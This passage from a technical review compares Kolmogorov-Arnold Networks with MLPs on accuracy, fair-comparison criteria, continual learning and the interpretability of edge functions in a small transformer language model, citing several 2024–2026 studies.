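Liu and colleagues' most accurate KANs are not necessarily their most readable. They fitted KANs and MLPs to 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, for which no exact small KAN is known. The KANs consistently had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. For a Jacobian elliptic function, the best KAN had an error of 0.00013 and the MLP 0.00065. The smallest KAN with an error under 0.01 had two hidden nodes, but its error was 0.0073, about 11 times the MLP's. A researcher who wants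 only a few plots to inspect may have to accept a much worse fit.

### Performance at equal size and equal cost

Whether KANs are more accurate than MLPs depends heavily on what the comparison holds equal. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) matched the networks either by number of parameters or by number of arithmetic operations. The two criteria give very different results because splines add many parameters and even more operations. By the paper's formulas, a connection in a KAN with cubic splines and five grid intervals has 11 parameters and takes about 262 operations, compared with 1 parameter and 2 operations in an MLP.

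| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN better on 7 |
| 8 formulas, equal operations | KAN better on 2, worse on 1, otherwise about equal |
| 8 machine learning datasets | MLP better on 6 |
| 8 image datasets | MLP better on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP better on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP better on one, no clear winner on the other |

Yu and colleagues then gave the MLP learned B-spline activation functions. This MLP matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas. It also matched the KAN on two machine learning datasets where the KAN had done at least as well as the ordinary MLP. It made little difference whether the splines were applied before or after the linear map, or whether there was one per edge or one per node. This is good evidence that the KAN's advantage on formulas comes from splines, not from placing functions on edges.

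Yu and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during training and the best configuration at each size, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. But this probably did not favor the MLP, because they tried many more KAN configurations than MLP configurations.

They also question Liu and colleagues' claim, based on one-dimensional functions, that KANs learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. When they trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits, one group after another, the KANs' accuracy on the first two groups fell to zero, while the MLPs still classified about half to three quarters of those digits correctly.

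Results vary between benchmarks. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs had higher test accuracy than MLPs on 9 of 12 structured datasets. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) shows how much such a result can depend on the MLP used for comparison. In this benchmark, networks search for the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twisted pattern in a physical field. The KAN's energy was $9\times10^{-4}$ lower than that of an MLP with tanh activations and default settings. The difference was below $10^{-4}$ when the MLP had a tuned learning rate and used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Which of these two networks had the lower energy depended on whether training was limited by passes through the data or by time.

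### Edge functions in a language model

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) uses KANs as the feedforward layers of a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters. The model has 884,736 edge functions, too many to inspect by eye, so Alves and Vicente reconstructed them all and measured them automatically. Only 0.4 percent were inactive. They scored each curve's nonlinearity by dividing the size of the residual from its best linear fit by the size of the curve. By this score, 87.8 percent of the curves were clearly nonlinear.

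Nonlinearity does not distinguish KANs from MLPs, however. Alves and Vicente made similar curves for an ordinary MLP by varying one input while holding the others at zero. The median score was 0.268 for the MLP and 0.281 for the KAN. The KAN differs in that its output is exactly the sum of its curves, so removing or editing one has a known effect on the layer. The MLP's neurons combine all inputs before applying the nonlinearity, so its curves do not add up to its output.

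Two other measurements initially looked more impressive. Four basic shapes accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation among the curves in each layer. Among the 50 most active curves per layer, over 90 percent closely fitted one of six simple formulas, usually a cubic polynomial. Alves and Vicente then repeated the analysis with finer spline grids:

| Grid intervals | Functions that make up each curve | Validation loss | Variation in four shapes, trained | Same, untrained | Active curves that fit a simple formula |
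|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.312 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.371 | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.02 | 62% | not reported | 1% |

With two grid intervals, every curve is a combination of the same six functions, so four shapes capture nearly everything even before training. Training partly explains the fit to simple formulas, since only about 63 percent of the active curves fitted one in an untrained network with the coarsest grid. But that result also largely disappears on a finer grid. A model can therefore look more interpretable because its designer allowed fewer curve shapes.

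Alves and Vicente attribute the decline to the finer grids alone, because they consider the losses for the first three grids comparable. But the loss rises by 0.024 from the coarsest grid to the next, about twice the difference in loss between the coarsest KAN and an ordinary MLP in the same experiment. Poorer training may therefore explain part of the decline. Still, the coarsest grid also gave the lowest loss, so someone building this model would have no reason to prefer a finer one.

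The measurements on the coarsest grid were almost the same in models trained on BabyLM, a collection of simple and transcribed language with a different vocabulary. They were also useful for pruning, since removing the least active 20 to 25 percent of edges raised the loss by less than 0.005. But an MLP could be pruned nearly as much. With 30 percent removed, the loss rose by 0.008 in the KAN and by 0.011 in the MLP. Removing a quarter of the KAN's edges also still leaves more than 660,000 curves, compared with three in Liu and colleagues' pruned example.

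The curves are also hard to interpret because of their inputs. In Liu and colleagues' example, the horizontal axis of a plot is a variable with a known meaning. In the language model, each edge instead connects one coordinate of the vector entering the layer to one coordinate of the vector leaving it. A smooth curve between two such coordinates explains little unless we know what they represent, which the audit does not test.

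KANs showed no consistent advantage in the performance tests. Alves and Vicente trained four kinds of feedforward layer on BabyLM, with ten seeds each, and evaluated them on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. An ordinary MLP scored 62.4 percent, a gated MLP 63.0, and two KAN variants 62.8 and 63.1. The ordinary MLP did best on a supplementary set of sentence pairs. All four scored at chance on a test of world knowledge.

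The KANs that kept up share one learned function among a whole group of coordinates and then apply ordinary weight matrices. This makes them close to MLPs with learned activations, and they lack the readable curves of other KANs. The spline KAN from the audit scored about 59 percent on a shorter version of BLiMP, compared with about 63 percent for the best networks. In single runs with larger models, KAN variants also did worse than MLPs of the same size. With 286 million parameters, for instance, the better variant needed 0.890 bits per byte of text and the MLP needed 0.846.

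A difference in accuracy between KANs and MLPs can be attributed to the architecture only if both have the same number of parameters, the same amount of compute, equally careful tuning, and equally flexible learned functions. A comparison of readability should also give both networks inputs with equally clear meanings and apply the same sparsity training and pruning until they have equal error and the same number of parts to inspect. Smoothness scores like those of Alves and Vicente would still be only a substitute for testing whether people shown the parts can predict what each network does on new inputs.
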